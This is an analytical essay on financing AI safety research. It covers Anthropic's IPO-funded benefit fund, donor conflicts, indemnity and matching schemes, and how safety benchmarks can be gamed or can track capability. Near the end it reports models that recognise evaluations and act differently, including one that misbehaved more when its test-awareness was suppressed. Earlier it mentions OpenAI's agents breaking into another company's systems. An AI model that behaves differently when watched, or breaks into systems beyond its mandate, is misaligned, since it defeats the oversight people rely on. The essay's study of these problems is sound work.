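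Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Five percent of that is $75 billion, or 250 times the example fund. The extra shares would make the fund grow faster than the company. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the value rose by half, a 7 percent stake would be worth about $158 billion, more than double the original $75 billion.

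Little of this money may reach alignment research. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It rules out lobbying and political giving. Its own research on safety and interpretability will stay inside the company, because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. A safety nonprofit could presumably receive a donation, but Anthropic has not set aside a share for such groups. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary, so an outside researcher who applied to it would in effect be asking a frontier developer for money.

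Separately from the new fund, Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, though the pledges are not binding, according to Mint. Pollard values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the listing price. That is about 7.5 percent of the company, and the new fund brings the total to about 12.5 percent. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, put the total for public purposes at roughly 20 percent, which presumably includes other commitments.

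### When a fund's wealth rises with AI shares

Much of the new philanthropic money comes from the AI companies whose risks it might help study. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Pollard cites a blog post by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that gives a similar figure of at least $37 billion. Both figures cover all causes, including global health and animal welfare. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

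A donor who owns AI shares loses money when safety research lowers the companies' value. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case. It holds 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). If one of its grantees found a fault that took 10 percent off OpenAI's value, the foundation would lose about $13 billion, or 52 times its expected safety grants of $250 million for 2026.

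That doesn't show that the foundation has avoided awkward research. The same donors also pay for some of the outside scrutiny. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on how much frontier AI companies are worth. Even a donor who didn't want to protect the companies would have less to give if the companies' shares fell.

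Some donors could reasonably want this exposure. If AI advances faster than expected, AI shares will probably rise, and a fund that owns them will have more money when safety research is most urgent. A fund that sells its shares early would lose this advantage.

If A, B and C had paid the example fund in their own shares instead of cash, and a serious accident then halved the price of those shares, the fund would be left with $150 million just when governments and developers most wanted its research. The researchers might also hesitate to publish a finding that could reduce their funding.

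A fund can avoid most of this by selling donated shares on a schedule fixed in advance and promising grants only from cash it already holds. It gives up some of the gain from a boom but can still pay its grantees after a crash. That seems worthwhile for a fund that investigates the companies whose shares it holds.

### How much to raise

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to estimate how much a whole society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers put on preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 per person a year, or about 5 percent of the economy.

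Jones's model refines this estimate by weighing consumption today against the chance of being alive later. In simplified form, society chooses spending *x* per person to make the following as large as possible:

value of consuming (*y* − *x*) now + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × value of the future

Here *y* is income per person and *δ*(*x*) is the probability of catastrophe, which falls as spending rises. Society should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the risk by too little to justify the lost consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million, another $1,000 per person is worth spending only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percentage points.

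How much to spend depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. Klement's *preventing the terminator scenario* summarises several of Jones's results. In the main case, where spending can halve the risk over ten years, the best amount is about four times what the US government spends on defence. If the risk is only half as large, the best amount is 8.3 percent of output a year. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9 percent. Counting the welfare of future generations raises the best amount to 29.5 percent. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

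For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. Most of that was lost economic activity, not research spending. A society could likewise give up several percent of output to address AI risk by accepting slower progress, so Jones's percentages are not a target for a research fund.

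*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at an even larger figure by comparing a future in which very powerful AI is risky with one in which it is certain to go well but people give up part of their consumption every year, forever. Even if the chance of catastrophe is only about 1 percent, a low estimate that the paper attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption for the safe future. This is how much complete safety would be worth if money could buy it, but nobody knows how to eliminate the risk by spending that much.

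Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is. But the estimates are so far above actual spending that the exact figure hardly matters. One percent of US output is about $300 billion a year, more than 160 times what the main outside funders expect to give in 2026.

The models assume that spending reduces the risk at a given rate. This is doubtful for $300 billion while the field is short of researchers, so the models do not establish that a fund could use that much well. Jones's results do suggest that a good project is unlikely to be too expensive for society. The amount to raise each year should therefore depend on how many good projects there are and how many people are able to do them.

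### A compulsory indemnity with fees based on risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk they create and spending some of the proceeds on research. The proposal addresses the problem that lawsuits can't make a company pay more than it is worth. The government would indemnify developers, promising to cover the damages they would owe, in return for a fee paid in advance. Every developer that trains a model above a set size would have to join and pay for each training run.

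The fee would rise with experts' estimates of the risk and with size, measured as effective computing power (the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the methods are). If experts think a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the fee would equal the expected damage of $100 million. Safeguards that cut the chance to 1 in 20,000 would save the developer $50 million. Without the scheme, a developer worth $100 billion would treat the same risk as an expected loss of $10 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

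The US scheme for nuclear power set fees more crudely, multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant. Trout wants a fee that falls when a developer takes more care, which requires good estimates of risk. Developers know the most about their own systems but also have the strongest reason to understate the danger.

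A government agency would therefore estimate how harmful each type of disaster would be, and survey outside experts and the developers about how likely it is. It would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer earns

ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

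so it scores well if it is more common than respondents expected.

Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a particular disaster is above 1 in 10,000. Respondents predict on average that 20 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. A yes scores ln(40/20), or 0.69, and a no scores ln(60/80), or −0.29. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

The method encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. An expert who has seen a worrying test result will suspect that other experts have seen something similar, and that people who haven't seen it will underestimate how many respondents say yes. The expert therefore expects yes, the honest answer, to be surprisingly common. This reasoning holds only if enough of the other respondents are honest.

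A developer still gains from a low fee, so Trout adds several protections. Most respondents would be independent experts. The agency could ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee, or pay so much for good answers that lying would cost the developer more than it saved. It would fine developers that colluded on their answers and reward employees who reported the collusion. Respondents would be barred from surveying experts beforehand, because they would then know how the others were likely to answer.

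Even if the method ignores a developer's answers about itself, developer A may gain by exaggerating the danger, because its answers could still affect the fees that B and C pay. The scoring also rewards surprisingly common beliefs whether or not they are true. If most experts share the same mistake, the method pays them for it, and nobody can check estimates of a disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

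The indemnity would be of little use in the worst disasters, since no government could compensate anyone after human extinction. For those disasters, the fee would work only as a tax on risk. That may be enough, because the fee is meant to change what developers do before a disaster.

### Matching what developers give

Trout would use some of the fees to top up developers' own gifts to safety research. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, each developer would support the ones it liked, and the government would add money under a rule called quadratic financing. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the gifts to a project, the project receives

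(√*a* + √*b* + √*c*)²

in total. Three gifts of $4 million have square roots of 2, which add up to 6, so the project receives $36 million. A single gift of $12 million has the same cost to donors, but its square root squared is just $12 million.

| Gifts | Donors pay | Project receives | Public top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $12 million | $12 million | $12 million | None |
| Two of $6 million | $12 million | $24 million | $12 million |
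| Three of $4 million | $12 million | $36 million | $24 million |
| Twelve of $1 million | $12 million | $144 million | $132 million |

The rule gives the most money to projects that several developers support, because free riding does the most damage there. It also strengthens those developers' incentive to give. When all three give $4 million, one more dollar from A adds about $3 to the project. A gains 50 cents from every dollar spent, so it gets back $1.50 and has a reason to give. A lone donor's extra dollar adds only $1, so the donor still loses 50 cents.

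The gap between $12 million and $36 million creates an incentive for fraud. If A gives $12 million through three companies that look independent, it collects the $24 million top-up without any support from B or C. With twelve false identities, it would collect $132 million. A fund with three known contributors can prevent this fairly easily by counting all gifts from one corporate group as one.

Secret agreements are harder to stop. Suppose companies A and B each plan to give $8 million to a project of their own, which earns no top-up. If each company instead splits its $8 million equally between the two projects, each project receives $16 million. The companies spend no more than before, but the public adds a total of $16 million, even though each company funded the other's project only as a favour.

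Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, because developers will choose research that lowers their risk fees. If the example fund adopted the matching rule without those fees, A, B and C would probably choose research that helped their products, and they could easily agree on a project that made all their models more capable. The fund would therefore have to decide which projects qualify before it matched anything. It would also need to limit the top-ups, since $300 million covers only 12 projects that receive $24 million each.

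### When an insurer would pay for research

Private insurers sometimes also pay for safety research, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. The insurer can offset this by charging risky clients more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them or financing research. Insurance improves safety overall only if these measures outweigh the loss of care.

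Whether an insurer gains by funding research depends on how many of the developers it covers. Suppose each dollar of research saves 50 cents in accident costs at each of three developers, A, B and C, and that their insurers would otherwise pay those costs. An insurer that covers only A saves 50 cents for each dollar it spends, so it won't fund the research. If it did, any other insurers covering B and C would save money without contributing, so the free riders would be insurers instead of developers. A single insurer that covers all three developers saves $1.50 per dollar and therefore gains by funding the research.

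Trout recommends a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), to cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout doesn't expect one to form unless the law requires developers to buy such cover. The law should also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company.

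Trout is less hopeful about a law that requires broad but shallow cover. Insurers would then compete for routine business, and in other industries such competition has led some to charge too little or accept safety checks that exist only on paper. Customers and lawsuits already discourage many routine accidents. Insurance can add more where the victims are mostly outsiders, because a developer loses little business by harming them.

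The insurer also has no financial reason to fund research that only reduces losses above its policy limit. If it covers losses up to $10 billion, it gains nothing from research that reduces a $1 trillion disaster to a $100 billion one, because it pays $10 billion either way. Insurers can therefore supplement a research fund but are unlikely to pay for the research that matters most in the worst cases. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, and says the company did not finance the paper.

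### A fee on cooperation between developers

Mandatory insurance and levies both need a government. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme that developers would join voluntarily. A neutral matchmaker would pair developers that could gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research. A Pigouvian charge equals the harm an activity does to others, which here is the danger of faster AI development.

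The scheme builds on a model of a race in which each developer's AI project has a value *V*, which grows at an average rate *μ* but fluctuates. Finishing the project costs *I*. An unsafe release costs every developer *D*, and the developer that comes second gets a share *S* of the value. The probability that a release is safe is

*π* = 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*)

where *τ* is the time spent on safety research before release and *λ* is the speed at which that research makes progress.

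A racing developer releases its system when *V* reaches *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), because leading then pays more than following. The possible damage doesn't affect this decision, since the developer would suffer it either way. But the release is worth its risk only when *V* reaches (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). If this second value is higher, developers release systems when *V* is between the two, even though they expect to lose by it. Kapelko calls this range the Suicide Region.

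If *I* is $10 billion, *D* is $100 billion, *S* is 0.2 and *π* is 80 percent, developers release at a value of about $21 billion, although it would be better to wait until the value reaches $47 billion. That dangerous range disappears once *π* reaches about 97 percent. A windfall clause that split the gains equally would also remove it, because nobody would gain by being first.

Cooperation makes the danger worse at first, since it raises *V* and brings release closer. If a deal multiplies the two developers' combined value by *k*, the fee should be

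*r* = *λe*^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*

The first part, *λe*^(−*λτ*), is the safety that each extra year of research would add. The last part is the total time the two developers lose because of the deal. With *λ* = 0.4, *τ* = 4 years, *μ* = 50 percent a year and a deal that adds 5 percent to the developers' value, they lose 0.2 years in total. If *D* is $100 billion, the fee is about $1.6 billion.

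Developers will use the matchmaker only under three conditions, leaving aside its running costs:

- The fee must be lower than the cost of finding a partner and arranging the deal directly.
- It must also be lower than the joint gain from the deal, (*k* − 1)(*V*₁ + *V*₂).
- Half the fee, which is what one developer saves by going around the matchmaker, must be worth less than the future deals it would lose if the matchmaker then excluded it.

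Kapelko expects these to hold by a wide margin, but the example suggests otherwise. Two developers worth $20 billion each would gain $2 billion, so they could afford the fee. At $15 billion each, they would gain only $1.5 billion and would refuse to pay it. Even the richer pair would use the matchmaker only if a direct deal cost more than $1.6 billion to arrange. Agreeing on who owns joint discoveries and checking that a rival keeps its word are expensive, but probably cost less than that. If they cost $200 million, the developers can deal directly and have no reason to fear exclusion. A larger possible disaster makes the fee harder to justify, because the fee rises with *D* but the gain from the deal does not.

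Kapelko also argues that the fund's income will keep up with faster AI progress because the fee grows with the developers' value, but the fee formula doesn't contain that value, *V*. The fee even falls as safety research speeds up. If *λ* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example, the fee drops by about 60 percent. Kapelko suggests keeping it fixed instead, which would overcharge developers somewhat in the later years.

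If developers do keep making deals, the proof that the dangerous range eventually closes is fairly simple. Each fee pays for research that raises *λ*, so a steady flow of deals makes *λ* grow every year. The total progress, which is *λ* added up over time, then grows roughly with the square of time, and *π* approaches 1. At some point the remaining expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, is too small to keep the range open. This happens when total progress reaches

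*L* = ln(*D*(1 − 2*S*) / (*I* × *S*))

which is 3.4 in the example. If *λ* starts at zero and the fees add 0.2 to it each year, total progress after *t* years is 0.1*t*², and the range closes after 5.8 years. Twice as many deals would shorten this only to 4.1 years. A developer may also reach the dangerous range before it closes, so the scheme has to start while the most advanced projects are still well short of release.

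All this assumes that the money buys safety. Let *ρ* be the share that leaks into work that makes AI more capable, which speeds up the growth of *V*. In a simplified version of the model, the fund makes AI safe enough before the leading developer releases its system if

*F* × [*τΓα*(1 − *ρ*) − *Lκρ*] > *Lμ*₀

where *F* is the yearly income from fees, *Γ* measures how far the leader still has to go, and *μ*₀ is how fast *V* would grow without the leakage. The effect of a dollar is *α* on safety and *κ* on capability.

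Suppose *τΓα* is 3, *Lκ* is 2 and *Lμ*₀ is 1. The part in square brackets is then 3 − 5*ρ*. If 20 percent of the money leaks, the fund needs an income of more than 0.5 units. If 50 percent leaks, it needs more than 2 units. At 60 percent the bracket is zero and no income is enough. Above 60 percent, each extra dollar helps the leading developer more than it helps safety, so a bigger fund falls further behind.

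In the full version of the model, quadrupling the income halves the time that safety research needs, but it also quadruples the extra speed that leakage gives the leader. A very large fund would therefore lose the race if there were any leakage at all. Kapelko concludes that the matchmaker should pay only for projects whose measured leakage is below a strict limit, and that finding such projects matters more early on than raising a large sum.

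Kapelko argues that even a matchmaker with weak limits would do no worse than today's funders, who don't measure leakage either. But today's funders don't arrange deals that speed up AI development. If the matchmaker's research did only as much good as existing grants, those deals could leave everyone less safe, particularly if its fees replaced money that donors would have given anyway. Rivals that share computing power and data might also breach competition law.

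## Deciding what counts as safety work and measuring it

Kapelko's scheme fails if too much of its money goes to work that makes AI more capable, and other funds face the same danger. A person or body, called the assessor, has to decide whether a project is safety work and whether the developer has done what it promised. This is hard because some work, such as reducing factual errors, makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

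### Four things a fund can pay for

| Basis of payment | Example | What it captures | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $300,000 a year per safety researcher | Effort and resources | Whether the work achieves anything | Relabel existing staff |
| Outputs | $100,000 per published method or tool | Finished work that others can inspect | Whether it matters or anyone uses it | Split one result into several papers |
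| Tested properties | $1 million per point on a benchmark | How a model behaves in the test | How it behaves elsewhere | Train the model for the test |
| Expert judgement | A bonus for a good grade from a panel | Context, and work that nobody can score | Whatever the developer hides from the experts | Polish the evidence and leave out the failures |

Inputs are the easiest to count, because a company already keeps payrolls and computing logs, but they are also easy to relabel. Suppose developer A has 100 safety researchers and 60 engineers who stop its chatbot from giving customers wrong answers. If a fund pays $300,000 a year per safety researcher, moving those engineers into the safety department would earn A another $18 million a year without changing anyone's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors see confidential records of how a company allocates its computing power and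 interview its staff. Those checks would expose crude relabelling, but they would not settle an honest dispute about whether the 60 engineers do safety work.

Real inputs also differ in value, depending on what the developer gives up to supply them. In the main case that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models, moving computing power to safety from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers. If safety research is less productive, taking it from customers reduces the danger more, presumably because slower capability progress then prolongs the danger without researchers learning enough to make up for it. A fund that pays for computing therefore needs to know how useful the safety research is, which it can't learn from a computing log.

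Paying for outputs avoids rewarding people who are merely busy. But it can underpay a team that finds out why a promising method fails and has no tool to hand over, and overpay a team that publishes the same trivial result three times. Outputs can also be mislabelled. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways capability research comes to be seen as safety research. People assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work. Companies present ordinary progress as safety progress to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. And researchers describe their projects in terms of safety to win grants.

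Experts can look past labels and judge work that has no score. But they are slow, they disagree, and they can only judge what they see. Trout's survey method might make their answers more honest, but it would not reveal a failed test that A had not disclosed.

### How a reward for one task can harm another

Tests look like the most objective of the four, so a fund may be tempted to tie large payments to them. The standard economic argument against this comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They studied an agent, here the developer, who divides effort between tasks for a principal, here the fund. The fund can measure one task but not the other. It pays a fixed sum *β* plus *α* for each unit of measured performance, and the developer chooses its efforts to maximise

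*β* + *αm* − *C*(*m* + *u*) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

where *m* is effort on the measured task, *u* is effort on the unmeasured one and *C* is the cost of the total. The last term is the price of risk: *r* is the developer's dislike of uncertain income and *σ*² is the random error in the measure.

Their starkest result needs three assumptions. First, effort is equally burdensome on both tasks, so the developer cares only about the total. Second, the developer will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it divides that work. Third, the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Under these conditions, the best contract of this form sets *α* to zero and pays a fixed sum, even if the developer doesn't mind risk. Any bonus, however small, makes effort on the measured task pay better, so the developer puts all its effort there and the job is worth nothing.

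The result is milder when the tasks compete only partly. If the measure has no random error and the developer still does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the fund of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured effort, and *d* is the unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. Say an extra week of running security tests is worth $100,000, and an extra week of looking for dangers that no test covers is worth $200,000. If each week of testing displaces 0.3 weeks of the other work, the fund should pay $40,000 for it. If it displaces half a week, the fund should pay nothing. But if testing makes the other work easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should exceed $100,000. Random error in the measure makes a positive bonus smaller.

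Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

The model's assumptions only partly fit AI developers. A developer can hire more people, so one task need not completely displace the other, although experienced safety researchers are scarce. The assumption about unpaid work is more doubtful. A company that cares only about profit does no safety work beyond what its customers, insurers and regulators reward, and a fixed payment would not induce it to do more. The model is therefore a reason to be wary of large bonuses for test scores, but it does not justify paying developers without conditions.

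Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A fund could pay A for passing security tests and give outside researchers fixed grants for research that nobody can score. But only A can do some of the unmeasured work, such as making sure its staff feel free to object to a launch.

### A fund that buys test scores

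Suppose the example fund pays $1 million for each point by which A's model improves on a public safety benchmark. A can raise the score by making the model safer, which costs $2 million a point, or by training it on questions like those in the benchmark, which costs $100,000 a point and doesn't change how the model behaves outside the test.

| Payment per point | A's profit per point from real improvement | A's profit per point from test training |
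|---|---|---|
| $1 million | −$1 million | $0.9 million |
| $3 million | $1 million | $2.9 million |

At $1 million a point, A loses money on real improvement and makes money on test training, so it does only test training. If the score rises by 20 points, the fund pays $20 million, A spends $2 million, and the model is no safer. Tripling the payment makes real improvement profitable, but A still chooses test training, which earns it $1.9 million more per point because the fund pays the same for both and test training costs less.

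The fund can change this only by making a false improvement likely to fail. If the assessor detects test training with probability *q* and then refuses to pay, A prefers real improvement when

*q* × payment per point > $1.9 million

and the payment also exceeds $2 million. At $3 million a point, the assessor has to catch at least 64 percent of cases. At $1 million, even perfect detection would not help, since A would simply do neither.

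### Safety scores that follow capability

If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can collect the payment without cheating, by building the larger model it was going to build anyway. Ren and colleagues made the first systematic study of how many safety benchmarks have this flaw.

Ren and colleagues scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine the 12 results into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relation and −100 percent means the reverse order. They treated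 anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8 percent |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 percent |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 percent |
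| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 percent |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2 percent |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31.4 percent |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8 percent |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 percent |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation with training compute was similar in most cases, so a developer could often raise its safety score just by spending more on training. The negative figures show that more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help build a weapon, so higher scores in the first four rows did not mean that the models were safer overall.

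The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. One that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one at 60 percent on both. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, because it also penalises inaccuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone, which would give both models zero. A fund that paid for better Brier scores would mostly be paying for more knowledgeable models.

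The study is of limited use for deciding payments. It compares different models, so it can't show whether a particular method made a given model safer. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too. Ren and colleagues also conclude that theoretical work on alignment has been a poor guide to research, but their data don't establish this. A weak test of alignment may track capability even if alignment is a separate problem, in which case the field needs a better test.

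Later studies support the general warning, but the pattern depends on what a test measures. Ren and colleagues suspected that scores on tests of moral knowledge follow capability more closely than scores on tests of how a model tends to act. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, is consistent with this. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 (1 is perfect agreement) between safe behaviour and general quality.

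Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. How well models separated safe records from unsafe ones correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but how often they correctly cleared the safe ones correlated with it at only 0.16. A developer could also exploit R-Judge's headline score, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

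Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe cases as safe on R-Judge. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues did not expect tests of different behaviour to agree, but the disagreement means a fund's choice of test could change which developer gets paid.

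Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often rank models in quite different orders, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. The bias score BBQ-accuracy agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

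Most benchmarks also ignore how bad a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent score safety only as pass or fail. On those benchmarks, a model that tells one rude joke in 100 answers gets the same score as a model that gives one usable poison recipe in 100 answers.

### Screening for capability leakage

Capability leakage happens directly when A uses safety money to train a better model and reports the higher TruthfulQA score as a safety result. It can also happen when researchers have good intentions. Ren and colleagues argue that much research on scalable oversight, which is meant to let people supervise models that know more than they do, has turned into making models better at mathematics.

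Leakage can also be indirect. In Gan's model, developers race faster when they have to spend more on safety or when safety research becomes more productive. In one case, developers raised the share of computing they used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 66 percent. Across the cases with more productive research, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. No test of a single project can detect this, so the fund still needs its contractual limit on risky research.

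A fund can screen for direct leakage in three steps. The first is to ask for the benchmark's correlation with capability, which Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to report, and to avoid paying for scores on benchmarks where that correlation is high. The estimate should cover as many models as possible. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, but it vanished when they tested 18.

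Next, the assessor would test the same model with and without the new method. If the model's safety score rises by six points and its capability stays the same, the method probably deserves the payment. If its capability also rises by five points, A had a commercial reason to adopt the method anyway. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such comparisons voluntarily, because in some fields the practice faded as a benchmark became popular. Funds can make the comparison a condition of payment.

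If A has trained a new model, there may be no earlier version to compare it with. The assessor can instead subtract the safety gain expected from capability alone. Suppose past models gained 0.8 safety points for each capability point, and A's new model gains 10 capability points and 11 safety points. Capability accounts for 8 of the 11 safety points, so the fund pays for 3. A could exploit this rule by making its model do badly on the capability test, so the assessor should also look at the results A shows its customers.

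None of these steps works for a research proposal, since there is no model to test yet. Reviewers must instead judge whether a developer with no interest in safety would want the result. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* shows how a funder can describe eligible work without relying on a score. Its 2026 agenda covers ways to understand and predict misaligned behaviour, measurements and remedies that still work under new conditions, and ways to oversee systems more capable than their supervisors. Overseeing such systems is a worthy aim, but proposals for it need the closest review because Ren and colleagues found that benchmarks in this area were the most closely tied to capability.

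A fund should judge work by whether it improves safety more than ordinary development would, and should not reject it just because it also improves capability a little. For example, a model that accurately signals when its answers are uncertain is both safer and more useful.

### Two public measures as payment criteria

A fund could save trouble by adopting an existing measure. The best-known grades for whole companies come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven independent experts graded the areas they knew about, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and three companies failed.

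The index shows where a company is weak, but it would be a poor basis for payments. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A developer could raise its scores on these ten by publishing documents. The institute relies mainly on public information and says it can't check companies' claims independently, so a developer that hides a problem may score higher than one that reports it.

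The grades are also too sensitive to individual opinions. Experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the overall score is the average of the six areas. OpenAI scored 2.28 and needed 2.3 for a C+. If one of the seven experts had raised one area's grade by a full letter, the total would have risen by at least 0.024, about what OpenAI lacked, and by more if some experts hadn't graded that area. If $20 million had depended on OpenAI's overall grade, the experts would have come under heavy pressure.

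Some of the tests in the index leave little improvement for a fund to reward. One of the index's indicators is HELM Safety, a group of five benchmarks from Stanford University. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent on three parts of HELM Safety, where almost every model passes almost every question.

The index also shows why a fund should not pay for a policy as soon as a company publishes it, since the company may later go back on it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits.

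FAR.AI made a much narrower measurement, comparing how well the safeguards of four leading models resist people who try to get dangerous help from them (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It ran the same attacks on each model under the same conditions and estimated how much effort an attacker would need. The gap between the strongest and weakest safeguards was very wide, and developers already use defences that would close it.

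This is closer to what a fund could pay for. It tests an outcome instead of a document, and the risk of leakage is lower because resistance to such attacks did not rise with capability in Ren and colleagues' study. FAR.AI also keeps some of its attacks secret, which makes it harder to train for the test. But it calls the leaderboard a floor, not a certificate of safety, because it covers only some possible attacks. The leaderboard also doesn't measure whether a model would deceive its developer or how well the company guards the model against theft.

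A model could resist every attack by refusing every request. To account for this, Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one and counts refusals of both. A payment rule should do the same.

Paying companies to reach FAR.AI's minimum standard would also be unfair, because some developers already have the defences it consists of, and the fund would reward those that had neglected their safeguards. It would be better to make the standard a condition of receiving any money, and to pay for protection beyond it. However, the field has no settled scale for measuring that extra protection yet. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

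### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving in the test as it does with customers, which is increasingly doubtful. The Information reports that in Anthropic's tests, its Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

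The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies from this year. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that openly available reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mentioned a test tended to behave more safely, and that this awareness caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests on FORTRESS. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it suspected a test. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more in scenarios designed to tempt it.

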